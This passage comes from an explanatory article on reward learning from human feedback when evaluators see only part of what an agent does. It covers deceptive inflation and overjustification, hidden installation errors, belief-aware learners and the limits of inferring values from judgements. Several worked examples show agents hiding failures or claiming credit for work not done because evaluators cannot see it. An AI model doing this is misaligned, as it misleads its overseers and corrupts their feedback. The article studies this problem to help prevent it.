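overestimation error: E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s))

underestimation error: E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s))

For any sequence, at least one of these is zero. Averaging each over a policy's behaviour gives Ē⁺(π) and Ē⁻(π). The researchers then compare the policy with a reference policy, the one with the highest true return.

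A policy shows deceptive inflation if both its average overestimation error and its observed return are higher than the reference policy's. Emmons gave Filan the example of a child who has to clean the house but would rather play, and sweeps the dirt under the couch. The parents think the house is cleaner than it is.

A policy shows overjustification if it has a lower average underestimation error than the reference policy but also a lower true return. The same child might carry a broom through the living room on every trip so that the parents can see the cleaning is under way. The parents become better informed, but the work takes longer and they can't watch television in peace. Emmons accepted that people lose something this way because they are cautious and want evidence that the system is behaving well. The incentive to overjustify can also be useful, since it encourages a system to reveal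 good work that evaluators would otherwise miss.

Neither definition requires intent. A system might discover by trial and error that certain behaviour earns approval, without representing anyone's beliefs. This makes the definition of deceptive inflation easier to apply, but whether behaviour meets it then depends on the evaluator. Emmons imagined a robot opening a refrigerator door and an evaluator somehow concluding from this that the robot had cleaned the whole house. He thought the word "deception" fits best when training has selected the behaviour because it earns approval.

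Theorem 4.5 of the paper connects these definitions to training, assuming deterministic observations. Let π* be a policy with the highest true return but not the highest observed return, and let π_obs be a policy with the highest observed return but not the highest true return. Then π_obs must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with π*.

The proof is short. For every state sequence, E⁺(s) − E⁻(s) = G_obs(s) − G(s). Averaging over a policy's behaviour gives

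Ē⁺(π) − Ē⁻(π) = J_obs(π) − J(π)

Compared with π*, π_obs has a higher J_obs and a lower J, so J_obs − J is larger for π_obs. This difference equals Ē⁺ − Ē⁻, so π_obs must have a higher Ē⁺ or a lower Ē⁻. A higher Ē⁺ together with a higher J_obs is deceptive inflation, and a lower Ē⁻ together with a lower J is overjustification. A worse policy can therefore have a higher J_obs only if the evaluator's errors favour it by more than the difference in true return.

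The theorem is general, but it mostly classifies failures and doesn't predict which will occur or how large the loss will be. The names can also be misleading, as an example from the paper's appendix shows, here with illustrative numbers. Suppose four outcomes, a, b, c and d, are worth 10, −20, 6 and 4. The evaluator can't distinguish a from b or c from d, and considers the two outcomes in each pair equally likely. Then a and b both look worth −5, while c and d both look worth 5. If trying for d carries a small risk of producing b, training selects c, which is worth 4 less than a. The evaluator underestimates c by 1 but would have underestimated a by 15, so this counts as overjustification, even though the system is avoiding an option that looks bad rather than showing off its work.

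### When hiding errors pays

In the installation example, whether the agent hides an error depends on how suspicious the evaluator is. Installing the driver adds 1 to the return, and installing CUDA adds 10. A failed CUDA installation subtracts 5, and hiding the error subtracts a further r because the user dislikes concealed failures. The total return is 1 if the agent stops after the driver, 11 if CUDA works, −4 if it fails visibly and −4 − r if it fails and the agent hides the error.

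A log with no further message could mean that the agent stopped or that it hid a failure. Its believed return is

(1 − p_hide) × 1 + p_hide × (−4 − r) = 1 − p_hide(5 + r)

When CUDA fails, an honest log looks worth −4, while a silent log looks worth 1 − p_hide(5 + r). When CUDA works, both methods look equally good. Hiding errors therefore has a higher observed return than logging them whenever

p_hide < 5/(5 + r)

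With r = 1, the evaluator has to be more than 83% sure that a silent log hides a failure before honesty becomes the better strategy. With r = 5, the threshold falls to 50%, because an evaluator who dislikes hidden errors more strongly needs only a modest suspicion to judge a silent log badly.

The next table sets r to 1 and varies both the chance that CUDA installs successfully and the evaluator's suspicion. Each cell gives the true return, then the observed return.

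| Chance of success | p_hide | Stop after driver | Try, log errors | Try, hide errors | Truly best | Selected by standard training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1.0 / −2.0 | 3.5 / 3.5 | 3.0 / 4.5 | Log errors | Hide errors |
| 50% | 90% | 1.0 / −4.4 | 3.5 / 3.5 | 3.0 / 3.3 | Log errors | Log errors |
| 10% | 50% | 1.0 / −2.0 | −2.5 / −2.5 | −3.4 / −0.7 | Stop | Hide errors |
| 10% | 90% | 1.0 / −4.4 | −2.5 / −2.5 | −3.4 / −2.9 | Stop | Log errors |

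The first row shows deceptive inflation: hiding errors lowers true return by 0.5 but gains 1.5 from overestimation, for a net gain of 1. In the second row, the evaluator is suspicious enough to make honesty the better choice.

When success is unlikely, the evaluator's suspicion no longer solves the problem. The agent should stop after installing the driver, but an evaluator who sees the silent log suspects a hidden failure. At 90% suspicion, the agent does better by overjustifying, which here means attempting an installation that will probably fail just to show that it isn't hiding anything.

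No level of suspicion makes stopping the preferred choice in this case. A hidden attempt that fails produces the same log as stopping, and one that succeeds looks much better. So if success is possible at all, trying and hiding the errors has a higher observed return than stopping.

Lang and colleagues checked the theory by training a simulated agent. They gave a reward learner all 28 pairs of distinct state sequences and the exact probability that the simulated evaluator would prefer each sequence in a pair, then computed the best policy for the learned reward. With the chance of success fixed at 50%, they varied r and p_hide. The agent switched between hiding and logging errors exactly where the formula predicts.

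Accurate beliefs would remove the problem, but they are hard to achieve. Lang and colleagues prove that J_obs equals J if the evaluator knows the policy and reasons perfectly about its behaviour. In the example, such an evaluator would know that a silent log means failure if the agent always tries and hides its errors, but is harmless if the agent always stops. But evaluators usually label behaviour before training is finished, and Filan pointed out that their beliefs also affect what the agent learns. If they trust the agent, it learns to hide errors and their trust becomes mistaken, while if they are very suspicious, it learns to prove its honesty and their suspicion becomes excessive.

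### When needless detail pays

In the second example, the agent installs Python and can then try to install NumPy, a package for numerical work. By default, the log shows failures but not successes. A verbose setting also shows successes, but the evaluator dislikes the long output. Compared with stopping after Python, a successful installation adds 5 to the true return, a failure subtracts 1 and a verbose success adds 5 − r.

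If the chance of success is 50% and r is 1, the default setting is best, with an average gain of 2, compared with 1.5 for the verbose setting. But a silent log could mean either that NumPy installed successfully or that the agent never tried. An agent that stops therefore appears to gain 5 × p_default, where p_default is the evaluator's confidence that NumPy installed successfully. If p_default is above 30%, stopping beats the verbose setting. This is deceptive inflation, because the agent gets credit for work it didn't do. Below 30%, training selects the verbose setting, which is overjustification.

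Training never selects the default setting, because its successes look the same to the evaluator as stopping and its failures look worse. Changing the evaluator's level of trust only changes which mistake the agent learns. In the simulations, the agent behaved as the theory predicted in all but four cases, where it used verbose logging instead of skipping the installation.

Another example in the paper's appendix shows that evaluators can't always fix this by changing how they answer. Suppose the best action usually produces an outcome that looks identical to a bad one, but occasionally produces a third outcome that looks different. A second action always produces the bad outcome, and a third action always produces the third outcome. If evaluators favour the appearance shared by the first two outcomes, the second action earns the most approval because it always produces that appearance. If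 they favour the third outcome, the third action wins. Standard training therefore won't prefer the best action, however evaluators answer. Training would have to account for the fact that different outcomes can look the same. Lang and colleagues test a learner that accounts for this, which helps but can leave some of the true return undetermined.

### From hidden events to misunderstood answers

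These examples are deliberately small, and the theory behind them is highly simplified. It assumes a single evaluator with fixed values who works out an expected return for every log. In the theory, standard training fails because the learner ignores the evaluator's limited view, but the main analysis of a learner that accounts for this view assumes the learner knows exactly what the evaluator saw. The theory also assumes that observations depend only on the state of the environment, which excludes a system that directly tells the evaluator how well it did. The theory and simulations show that limited views can produce these failures, but experiments are needed to measure how often they occur with real people.

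The largest simplification is the belief matrix, because a real computer has far too many possible states for anyone to assign a probability to each sequence of them. Lang and Forré suggest that people think about features instead, such as whether the installation worked or whether a proof is correct. In their version, the true return is the sum of each feature's actual strength multiplied by how much the evaluator values that feature. The observed return uses the same values but replaces the actual strengths with those the evaluator believes are present.

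This version also covers evaluators who see everything but misunderstand it, as usually happens with a polished wrong answer. Suppose an evaluator gives correctness a weight of 4 and clarity a weight of 1, with each feature scored from 0 to 1. A polished wrong answer with correctness 0 and clarity 1 is worth 1, while a correct but clumsy answer with correctness 1 and clarity 0.3 is worth 4.3. If the evaluator believes the polished answer's correctness is 0.9 and the clumsy answer's is 0.7, the answers seem to be worth 4.6 and 3.1. With β set to 1, the evaluator prefers the wrong answer 82% of the time. The answer's plausibility changes the evaluator's beliefs about correctness but not their values.

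Emmons had also hoped that partial observability could model limited reasoning. A chess program that examines ten times as many positions as a person in effect has information about the game that the person lacks, even though both have access to the whole board. He acknowledged that the 2024 paper proves nothing precise about this.

Features make the belief model smaller, but researchers still have to find out which features evaluators use and what evaluators believe about them. For a log with three possible messages, a researcher can write the beliefs down by hand. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) argues that beliefs specified by hand don't transfer to the open-ended tasks that language-model agents now perform.

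## What can be inferred when the evaluator's beliefs are known

An evaluator's beliefs are hard to write down outside small examples, and even a learner that knew them perfectly might be unable to work out what the evaluator values. Lang and colleagues prove how much a learner could infer if it knew the belief matrix B, what the evaluator saw before each choice, and the exact probability of every choice.

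### What the feedback determines

The choice probabilities reveal the differences between believed returns, so the learner can recover BG, the list of believed returns, up to a constant. It then has to work backwards from BG to the true return G. According to the paper's Theorem 5.2, a return function G̃ fits all the feedback if and only if

G̃ = G + G′ + c, where c is a constant and G′ belongs to ker B ∩ im Γ

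The kernel of B, written ker B, contains every change to the returns that cancels out when the evaluator averages over what might have happened. Suppose an evaluator who sees a certain log believes that two histories (complete state sequences) are equally likely. Raising the return of one by 2 and lowering the other by 2 leaves the believed return of that log unchanged.

Γ adds up the rewards of the states in a history. Its image, im Γ, contains every return function that such sums can produce. This limits the possible changes to the return function, because the same state occurs in several histories. Changing that state's reward to alter one return also alters others, and the feedback may rule out those other changes.

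The ambiguity is the set of changes in both ker B and im Γ. This follows because choices depend on G only through BG, so two return functions produce the same choices exactly when their difference, apart from a constant, is in ker B. If the evaluator sees everything, B is the identity matrix and its kernel contains only zero. The theorem then reduces to the earlier result that comparisons reveal the best policy.

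The constant c is harmless because it adds the same amount to every history. The rest of the ambiguity can change which policy looks best, and more labels would not reduce it because the theorem already assumes unlimited data.

### When two histories leave the same log

In the Python and NumPy example, there is no ambiguity. Only one log has two explanations: if it is silent after Python installs, the agent may have stopped or it may have installed NumPy successfully. The learner can still work out the return for stopping, because returns are sums of state rewards:

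G(install Python, then stop) = G(install Python, then fail at NumPy) + G(stop at once) − G(fail at NumPy at once)

In the last history, the agent tries NumPy without installing Python, which always fails. The reward for failing cancels, and each of the three histories on the right has a log with only one explanation. Once the learner knows the return for stopping, it can interpret the silent log. If p_default is 90%, this log looks worth 4.5 more than stopping. Dividing 4.5 by 0.9 gives 5, the true gain from installing NumPy.

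The same calculation does not work in the CUDA example. An agent that stops at once leaves an empty log, but so does an agent that tries CUDA immediately, fails and hides the error. The feedback therefore determines only a weighted average of the returns for stopping and for hiding a failure.

Successful CUDA installations cause a second ambiguity. The log of a success looks the same whether the agent chose to log error messages or discard them. Both kinds of success are worth 11, but the feedback determines only their average. If the evaluator considers them equally likely, a learner could conclude that success is worth 13 with errors discarded and 9 with errors logged. With a 50% chance of success, discarding errors would appear to be worth (13 − 5)/2 = 4 and logging them (9 − 4)/2 = 2.5. The true values are 3 and 3.5, so the learner would choose to discard errors even though its model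 of the evaluator's beliefs is correct.

Lang and colleagues tested a belief-aware learner on both examples. The learner adjusts each state's reward until the believed returns reproduce the simulated evaluator's choice probabilities, then computes the best policy for those rewards. The table compares it with the standard learner.

| Task | Chance of success | Evaluator's belief | Standard learner | Belief-aware learner | Truly best |
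|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA | 50% | p_hide = 50% | Hide errors | Hide errors | Log errors |
| CUDA | 10% | p_hide = 90% | Log errors | Stop | Stop |
| NumPy | 50% | p_default = 90% | Stop | Default logging | Default logging |
| NumPy | 50% | p_default = 10% | Verbose logging | Default logging | Default logging |

The standard learner fails in all four settings, while the belief-aware learner finds the best policy in three. In those three, it chooses behaviour that the evaluator underrates. In the second row, for example, the evaluator suspects a hidden failure and underestimates the return for stopping by 5.4, but the belief-aware learner corrects for this and stops.

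The ambiguity causes the failure in the first row. It is also present in the second row, where the researchers attribute the success to luck, though the odds of success were probably good. In the first row, logging errors is only 0.5 better than hiding them, so moving slightly more than 0.5 of value from one kind of success to the other reverses the choice. In the second row, stopping is 3.5 better than the next-best option. To close that gap, the learner would have to undervalue stopping by 3.5 or, because CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time, overvalue a logged success by 35.

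Knowing the evaluator's beliefs does not guarantee an improvement. The paper's appendix gives a case where some return functions that fit the feedback lead to worse policies than standard training does. The researchers suggest looking for learners that choose safe return functions from those that fit, or that act cautiously while several remain possible.

### From histories to features

Lang and Forré ask the same question about their belief model, which uses features instead of whole histories. It has two main parts. The ontology, λ, gives the actual strength of each feature in a history. The feature belief function, written here as e, gives the strengths that the evaluator believes are present after an observation. If w lists how much the evaluator values each feature, then

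true return = λ(s) · w

believed return = e(o) · w

The learner knows λ and e, and uses the feedback to find w. The model is complete if every w that fits the feedback gives the same true returns. This holds whenever the actual features of every history are a linear combination of the evaluator's feature beliefs about some observations. The evaluator can therefore be wrong about many items, as long as their beliefs vary enough overall.

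One of the paper's examples is code review. The next table shows what an evaluator believes about five pieces of code. The ratings are illustrative and come from values of −5 for a vulnerability, −2 for a syntax error, 1 for simplicity and 3 for validity.

| Code | Vulnerability | Syntax error | Simplicity | Validity | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
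| C | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| E | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −2 |

D contains a vulnerability that the evaluator has missed. Suppose first that the learner has only A to D. The beliefs in those four rows form a matrix, and multiplying it by w has to give the ratings. If w₁ to w₄ are the values of the four features, in the order of the table, this means

A: w₂ + w₄ = 1

B: w₃ + w₄ = 4

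C: 3w₂ + 2w₄ = 0

D: w₄ = 3

The last equation gives a value of 3 for validity. The first then gives −2 for syntax errors, and the second gives 1 for simplicity. But the matrix's first column is all zeros, so w₁ appears in none of the equations and a vulnerability can have any value. A value of +1 fits the ratings perfectly but would give D a return of 4, when its true return is −2.

Adding E removes the ambiguity. The evaluator notices the vulnerability this time, so the new row is w₁ + 3 = −2, and a vulnerability is worth −5. D and E have identical features, so the learner attributes the difference in their ratings to the evaluator's beliefs and can now correct the rating of D from 3 to −2.

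This calculation uses numerical ratings, as does most of the paper's theory. Comparisons give only the differences between believed returns, which is enough here because the difference between E and D is the value of a vulnerability. But the learner needs C, because the evaluator considers all the other items equally valid, so comparing only those would not show how much validity matters. For comparisons in general, Lang and Forré guarantee that a complete model gives the right answer only if the feature strengths add up to the same total for every history, and likewise for every observation.

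The same approach could work on the earlier dataset with hidden mistakes. A learner could infer how much evaluators value correctness from the pairs where they notice the mistake, then apply that estimate to the pairs where they don't. It would have to recognise the hidden mistakes itself and know that the evaluators had missed them. If evaluators never notice a certain kind of mistake, their feedback contains no information about how bad they would consider it.

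### Covering an unknown belief model

A slightly wrong belief matrix does limited harm when there is no ambiguity. In practice, though, nobody has a list of the features that evaluators use, so Lang and Forré ask when a learner can use a substitute model. A substitute covers the true model if, for every set of values the evaluator might hold, it can reproduce both the true returns and the feedback, even with completely different features. If the substitute covers the true model and is also complete, the learner can use it to infer the correct return function without knowing the true model.

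These two requirements can conflict. Adding features makes the true model easier to cover, but it can also add ambiguity. A covering model is always at least as ambiguous as the model it covers.

In one example, the evaluator watches from below a simulated hand and a button on a two-by-two grid. Turning a scene upside down doesn't change what the evaluator sees. If the learner allows the two versions to have different rewards, it can add 1 for pressing in one and subtract 1 for pressing in the other without changing the feedback. If it assumes that the evaluator values only pressing, regardless of orientation, the ambiguity disappears. The learner can still list every position separately, even though the evaluator thinks only about where the hand is relative to the button.

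One proposal for realistic tasks is to build the substitute from a foundation model, a large general-purpose model such as a language model. The learner would run the model on the complete history and treat its internal activations as the actual features. It would also take a version of the model that has the evaluator's blind spots, run it on what the evaluator saw, and treat those activations as the believed features. It would then find the weights that best predict the feedback from the believed features, and apply the same weights to the actual features.

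This could work without anyone naming the evaluator's features, as long as there is a linear translation from the activations to those features that is right for both actual and believed features. Research on sparse autoencoders, which translate a model's activations into concepts people can recognise, gives some reason to expect that such a translation exists for the actual features.

The difficult part is obtaining a version of the model with the evaluators' blind spots. If evaluators err only because they lack information, the same model will work if it receives only what they saw. This is close to ordinary preference learning, except that the reward model trains on the evaluator's view and later scores complete histories. This approach would not help when an evaluator sees all of a polished wrong answer but misunderstands it. For such cases, the researchers suggest prompting the model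 to think like a typical human evaluator, or using an earlier, less capable version from its training.

The prompt might change only what the model writes. Researchers can sometimes tell from a model's activations that a statement is false even when the model asserts it, so a model that imitates a mistaken evaluator may still represent the truth internally. On the other hand, a model trained to predict people's behaviour in experiments developed activations that help predict human brain activity. Lang and Forré call this step the most speculative part of their proposal. They did not test the proposal, and suggest starting with simulated evaluators whose features and beliefs researchers can set.

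### Beliefs about what the agent can do

An evaluator's preference can also depend on what they expect the agent to do next. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) describes a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road away from it. The short road is better for a perfect driver, but an evaluator who doubts the car's abilities may sensibly prefer the longer one. A learner that does not account for those doubts could infer that the evaluator dislikes short journeys.

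Their model keeps the usual S-shaped curve but changes what the evaluator compares:

P(clip a preferred to clip b) = σ(β[A(a) − A(b)])

A(a) is the total advantage of the actions in clip a. An action's advantage is how much better it is than the agent's typical choice in the same situation, counting everything that happens afterwards. The evaluator calculates this advantage for the policy they imagine the agent will follow after training. An earlier model assumed that the evaluator imagines a perfect agent.

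In this theory, an ideal belief is one that leads the evaluator to give the labels that produce the best trained policy. If the evaluator misjudges the long-run value of one action by δ, the trained policy loses at most δ/(1 − γ) in expected return. Here γ is the discount factor, the weight on each step's reward relative to the one before. With γ at 0.9, the loss is at most ten times the misjudgement. The proof assumes noiseless labels on single steps and a simple policy that follows all of them.

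The researchers then simulated an agent on a seven-by-seven grid with a goal and two cliff squares. The agent sometimes acted at random. The simulated evaluator labelled 100 routes, assuming some rate of random actions. The table gives the average return after training.

| Random actions the evaluator assumes | Agent: 0% | Agent: 10% | Agent: 30% | Agent: 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
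| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

An accurate belief gave the best result in three of the four columns, but the agent with 10% random actions did best when the evaluator assumed it was perfect. For the 30% agent, the accurate belief beat the next-best one by only about 0.4. The results support the idea that a clumsy agent generally does worse when the evaluator is overconfident in it, but they don't show that accurate beliefs are always best.

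Dandekar and colleagues also tested whether such beliefs affect real people. They showed one group a video of a self-driving car obeying the rules, a second group a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing, and a third group no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, each with a faster drive and a more cautious one, all of them legal. After attention checks and balancing, each group had 46 people.

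People who had watched the crashes chose cautious driving more often than those who had watched the safe car (p = 0.015), but the effect was small. Neither group differed significantly from people who saw no video, and the analysis used only extremely confident answers. This is modest evidence that expectations about an agent affect preferences. If they do, a model of the evaluator's beliefs needs to include those expectations as well as beliefs about what has already happened.

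### Beliefs computed from an imperfect model

The learner may also have to calculate the beliefs itself. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, study this problem when the true state is hidden and the learner has only observations and actions. They assume preferences follow the correct beliefs, meaning those that Bayes' rule gives with an accurate model of the environment. The learner applies the same rule, but with a model estimated from data.

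At each step, the learner predicts the next hidden state from the last action, then adjusts the probabilities to fit the new observation. If the learner's model is inaccurate, each step adds a new error. These errors distort the features the learner assigns to each history, and therefore the values it infers from the comparisons.

With constants and logarithms left out, their bound on the error in the inferred values is

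√(d/N) + √ε_b

where d is the number of features, N is the number of comparisons and ε_b is a bound on the average error in the learner's beliefs. More comparisons shrink the first term but not the second. Once N is of the order of 1/ε_b, further labels do little to improve the bound, and halving the second term requires cutting the belief error to a quarter. A synthetic experiment agreed with these predictions. The formula is an upper limit, so the actual harm from inaccurate beliefs may be smaller.

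In this setting, the evaluator makes no systematic error, but the learned reward can still have an error that more labels will not remove. A developer might wrongly blame the evaluators for this error, which comes from the learner's model of the environment.

The result also requires the learner's old mistakes to fade over time. Zolnouri and Cayci express this as

α = (1 − κ_P)(4 − 3κ_Φ) < 1

Here κ_P measures how much the possible next states overlap when the same action starts from different states, and κ_Φ measures how much the observations from different states overlap. Both range from 0 to 1. If κ_P is 0.8 and κ_Φ is 0.5, α is 0.5, and the expected belief error never exceeds twice the error the model adds in one step. If κ_P is 0, α is at least 1 and the guarantee doesn't apply. κ_P is 0 whenever two different states have no possible next state in common under the same action. This is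 the case in the CUDA example, where installing the driver changes a fresh session but does nothing in one that has already ended.

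## The case that judgements alone cannot separate values from errors

The belief-aware learners in the last section sometimes faced ambiguity even though they received information besides labels, such as the belief matrix. Sceptics raise the more basic problem that, in practice, learners are not given a model of the evaluator's errors, and doubt that a learner could infer one from the judgements alone.

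### A perfect predictor only imitates

Paul Christiano, who was first author on the 2017 paper on learning from comparisons, describes the easiest version of the problem in his essay *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. The learner has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and must find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano considers even this problem "wide open".

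Researchers normally prefer the model that predicts more accurately, but a perfectly accurate model of a person reproduces that person's mistakes too. To do better than the person, a system has to know which parts of their behaviour to discard. The error model supplies that knowledge, which is why Christiano calls it "the main affair".

The same problem arises with comparison labels. In the earlier hidden-mistake dataset, a perfect predictor of the labels reproduces the 90% majorities for polished wrong answers, and no one could tell from the percentage alone that the evaluators were mistaken.

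Christiano also doubts that anyone could write down the error model. It seems to him about as hard to describe how people fail to pursue fixed goals rationally as to describe human behaviour completely. Because evolution shaped the brain, a principled answer to what the brain optimises would probably be reproductive success, which isn't what people mean by their values. Progress in cognitive science might only show that the question was badly defined.

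He concedes that simple error models work in narrow domains where people behave more or less rationally, such as driving from one place to another. He expects them to fail for designing a city, running a company or setting policy.

Preference learning also has an advantage that the essay doesn't discuss. Someone who cannot do a backflip, or program a robot to do one, can still recognise a good one. A system that copies this person's judgement perfectly can therefore far outperform them at the task. Its performance is still limited by how well the evaluator judges, so Christiano's argument applies fully when evaluators mistake polished wrong answers for right ones, but is much weaker for backflips, which they can judge well.

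One reader of the essay suggested that where a person's preferences are unclear, the system could protect their ability to choose for themselves. This might limit the damage without identifying anyone's values. But the system would have to detect that the preferences are unclear, and a 90% majority makes them look clear.

### Many combinations of values and reasoning fit the same behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, formalised a similar worry. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which converts values into behaviour and contains all the person's skill, biases and false beliefs. The person's behaviour π is the action they would take in each situation, so p(R) = π. The learner sees π and has to find R.

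Behaviour alone places no restriction on R. Any reward function fits the behaviour if it is paired with a planner that ignores the reward and always outputs π. Observing the person in more situations doesn't help, because the argument already assumes the learner knows π perfectly. An earlier theorem by Everitt and colleagues shows that, whatever an AI system does without knowing R, there is some reward function under which it loses at least half as much as the worst possible choice could lose.

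Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do when several fit the data equally well, does not pick out the right one here. The table applies their argument to an evaluator who chooses the correct answer over a wrong one when the mistake is visible, and the wrong one when the mistake is hidden. The three middle rows are degenerate pairs, which fit the behaviour without explaining it sensibly.

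| Planner and reward | What the evaluator values | How the evaluator chooses |
|---|---|---|
| (p, R) | Correct answers | Picks the answer that seems correct, and is sometimes fooled by polish |
| (p_π, 0) | Nothing | Follows π regardless of reward |
| (p_g, R_π) | Making exactly the choices in π | Always takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
| (−p_g, −R_π) | Avoiding exactly the choices in π | Always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |
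| (−p, −R) | Wrong answers | Reasons as in the first row, but towards the opposite of what they want |

In the third row, the evaluator is perfectly rational and wanted every wrong answer they chose. Armstrong said in a talk about the result that the simplest explanations of human behaviour tend to be ones like this, such as "humans are fully rational".

The proof measures the complexity of an object by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A program for any pair (p, R) that fits the behaviour π can generate π with one short extra instruction that applies p to R. So π cannot be much more complex than the simplest pair that fits. A few more lines of code turn π into any of the three degenerate pairs. The complexity of each degenerate pair is therefore within a small constant of the minimum for any pair that fits.

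The pair in the last row takes only two more minus signs to write than the pair in the first. The planner −p applies p to the negative of the reward it receives, so the two signs cancel and the behaviour is the same. The Bradley–Terry formula has the same symmetry, because reversing the signs of β and every reward leaves σ(β(r(a) − r(b))) unchanged. Preference learning rules out the reversed values by assuming that β is positive, which no set of labels could confirm.

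Armstrong and Mindermann considered several other measures of simplicity. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't remove the degenerate pairs. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex doesn't either, because a learner could divide all situations into two groups and use a different degenerate pair for each. The proof does need a reasonable programming language, since someone could design one in which the right pair is a single symbol.

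They also conjecture that the reasonable pair is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones. One reason is that a reasonable pair has to specify how large every bias is. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. What counts as a bias also depends on who is judging. Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour, and people asked about a well-known puzzle in decision theory disagreed about which choice was rational.

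This part of the case is less convincing, because an explanation can be complicated and still be the shortest way to generate the behaviour. If people's actions really do come from values and flawed reasoning, a program that contains both might be the shortest one that produces π. The degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer, because they have to contain π too. Even then, the program with the right values would be only a couple of symbols shorter than one with their exact opposite.

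A learner therefore needs assumptions about which values people are likely to have and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and they compare the problem to David Hume's argument that facts about what is never establish what ought to be. People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and these judgements often agree. Since the theorem applies to people too, they must share some assumptions that they did not get from observation.

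The methods in the earlier sections all contain such assumptions, for example that choices follow the true reward apart from noise, or that the evaluator would choose well if their beliefs were correct. These assumptions seem modest. The theorem shows that a learner needs some assumptions of this kind. It does not settle whether a few plausible ones and enough data would be sufficient, though Armstrong and Mindermann hope they would be.

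Information about how someone reached a decision could also help. In an example from the paper's appendix, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a full house, which loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but Bob has been playing very confidently, and Alice calls. She may want the money and think the odds favour her, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and take his confidence as a sign that he has the tens. Her action is the same either way, but her reasoning starts from the cards in the first case and from Bob's manner in the second. Someone who could follow that reasoning could tell which outcome she wanted, provided they knew which parts of it referred to the cards and which to Bob.

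### Close calls and hidden differences

Armstrong and Mindermann allow any planner, however strange. A sceptic might hope that the problem disappears once researchers restrict themselves to sensible models of evaluators. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, finds that much of it remains in a model only slightly more general than Bradley–Terry:

logit q = η + β_z Δ

Here z is a pair of responses, q is the probability that the evaluator chooses the first response, and Δ is the first response's true reward minus the second's. The default, η, covers anything that favours one response regardless of its true reward, such as its position on the screen or its format. The multiplier β_z is a non-negative rationality parameter that can differ from pair to pair. It is small when the evaluator pays little attention to the difference that matters.

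The formula draws on rational inattention, an economic theory in which people weigh the benefit of a better choice against the effort of getting the information it requires. If each unit of information takes effort κ, the best trade-off multiplies the difference in payoff by 1/κ, so differences that take more effort to check have less influence on the choice. The theory gives Xing's formula exactly only under certain conditions, and Xing uses it as a simplified description of evaluators.

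A pair can be hard to judge because the responses are close or because the difference is hidden, such as a subtle security flaw in otherwise good code. If there is no default, the better response wins 55% of the labels when Δ is 0.2 and β_z is 1, and also when Δ is 4 and β_z is 0.05. A standard reward model fits a gap of 0.2 in both cases, although Δ is 20 times larger in the second.

Low attention alone can only move the vote share towards 50%. The 90% majorities for wrong answers in the hidden-mistake dataset also require a default that favours polish. With Δ at 4, β_z at 0.05 and η at −2.4, the correct answer gets 10% of the labels. If attention is the same for every pair and the default is the difference between the two responses' bonuses for looking right, the formula reduces to the earlier case in which the learned reward absorbs the bonuses.

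### When correct majorities give the wrong ranking

Uneven attention can cause errors even without a default. Xing proves that a set of scores can reproduce the evaluators' choice probabilities only if the logits add up to zero around every cycle of comparisons. For example, the logit for A over C must equal the logit for A over B plus the logit for B over C. This condition always holds when β_z is the same for every pair, because each logit is then a fixed multiple of the gap in true reward, but it usually fails when β_z varies.

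In Xing's example, A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. The table uses one of the settings for which Xing reports the result. The fitted shares come from solving the best-fit equations, assuming evaluators compare each pair equally often.

| Pair | True gap | β_z | Logit | Labels for the better response | Share predicted by the fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 60% | 47% |
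| A and C | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% | 73% |
| B and C | 1 | 2 | 2.0 | 88% | 75% |

A majority chooses the better response in every pair, yet the reward model ranks B first, with fitted scores of about 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C. This happens because C's weakness compared with B is obvious, so B beats C by a wide margin, while A's advantages are hard to see. B wins 64% of its comparisons on average and A wins only 60%, so the Borda count from the first section also ranks B first.

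More labels would only confirm this ranking. Leaving out the comparisons between B and C would fix it, because the other two pairs contain no cycle and A leads in both. The learned ranking therefore depends on which pairs the developer collected, even if the majority is right about every pair.

A method that used the majority for each pair, instead of fitting one score to each response, would also rank A first. Some researchers already train systems on general preference models, which don't assume a single score. This approach works well for this example, but it doesn't help when the majority is wrong.

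### Why labels cannot identify the cause

Xing also shows that the problem is more general than Bradley–Terry scores. Take any rewards v for the responses and any non-negative multipliers, and set the default for each pair to

η = logit q − β_z(v₁ − v₂)

where v₁ and v₂ are the rewards of the two responses. The formula then reproduces every choice probability exactly. Since v was arbitrary, the labels are compatible with any rewards at all. A larger reward model or more data of the same kind cannot change this. A prior that favours some rewards can select an answer, but the selection comes from the prior and not from the labels.

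If there are no defaults, the majority in each pair must favour the response with the higher true reward, because the multipliers are never negative. The labels then reveal the order of the compared responses, though not the size of the gaps in reward. But this assumption excludes the error at issue, a bias towards answers that look right.

Low attention is expensive even when it is known and there is no default. Xing derives a minimum number of labels for deciding which of two responses is better, given that one leads by a known amount δ:

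n ≥ 2(1 − 2α)² / [βδ tanh(βδ/2)]

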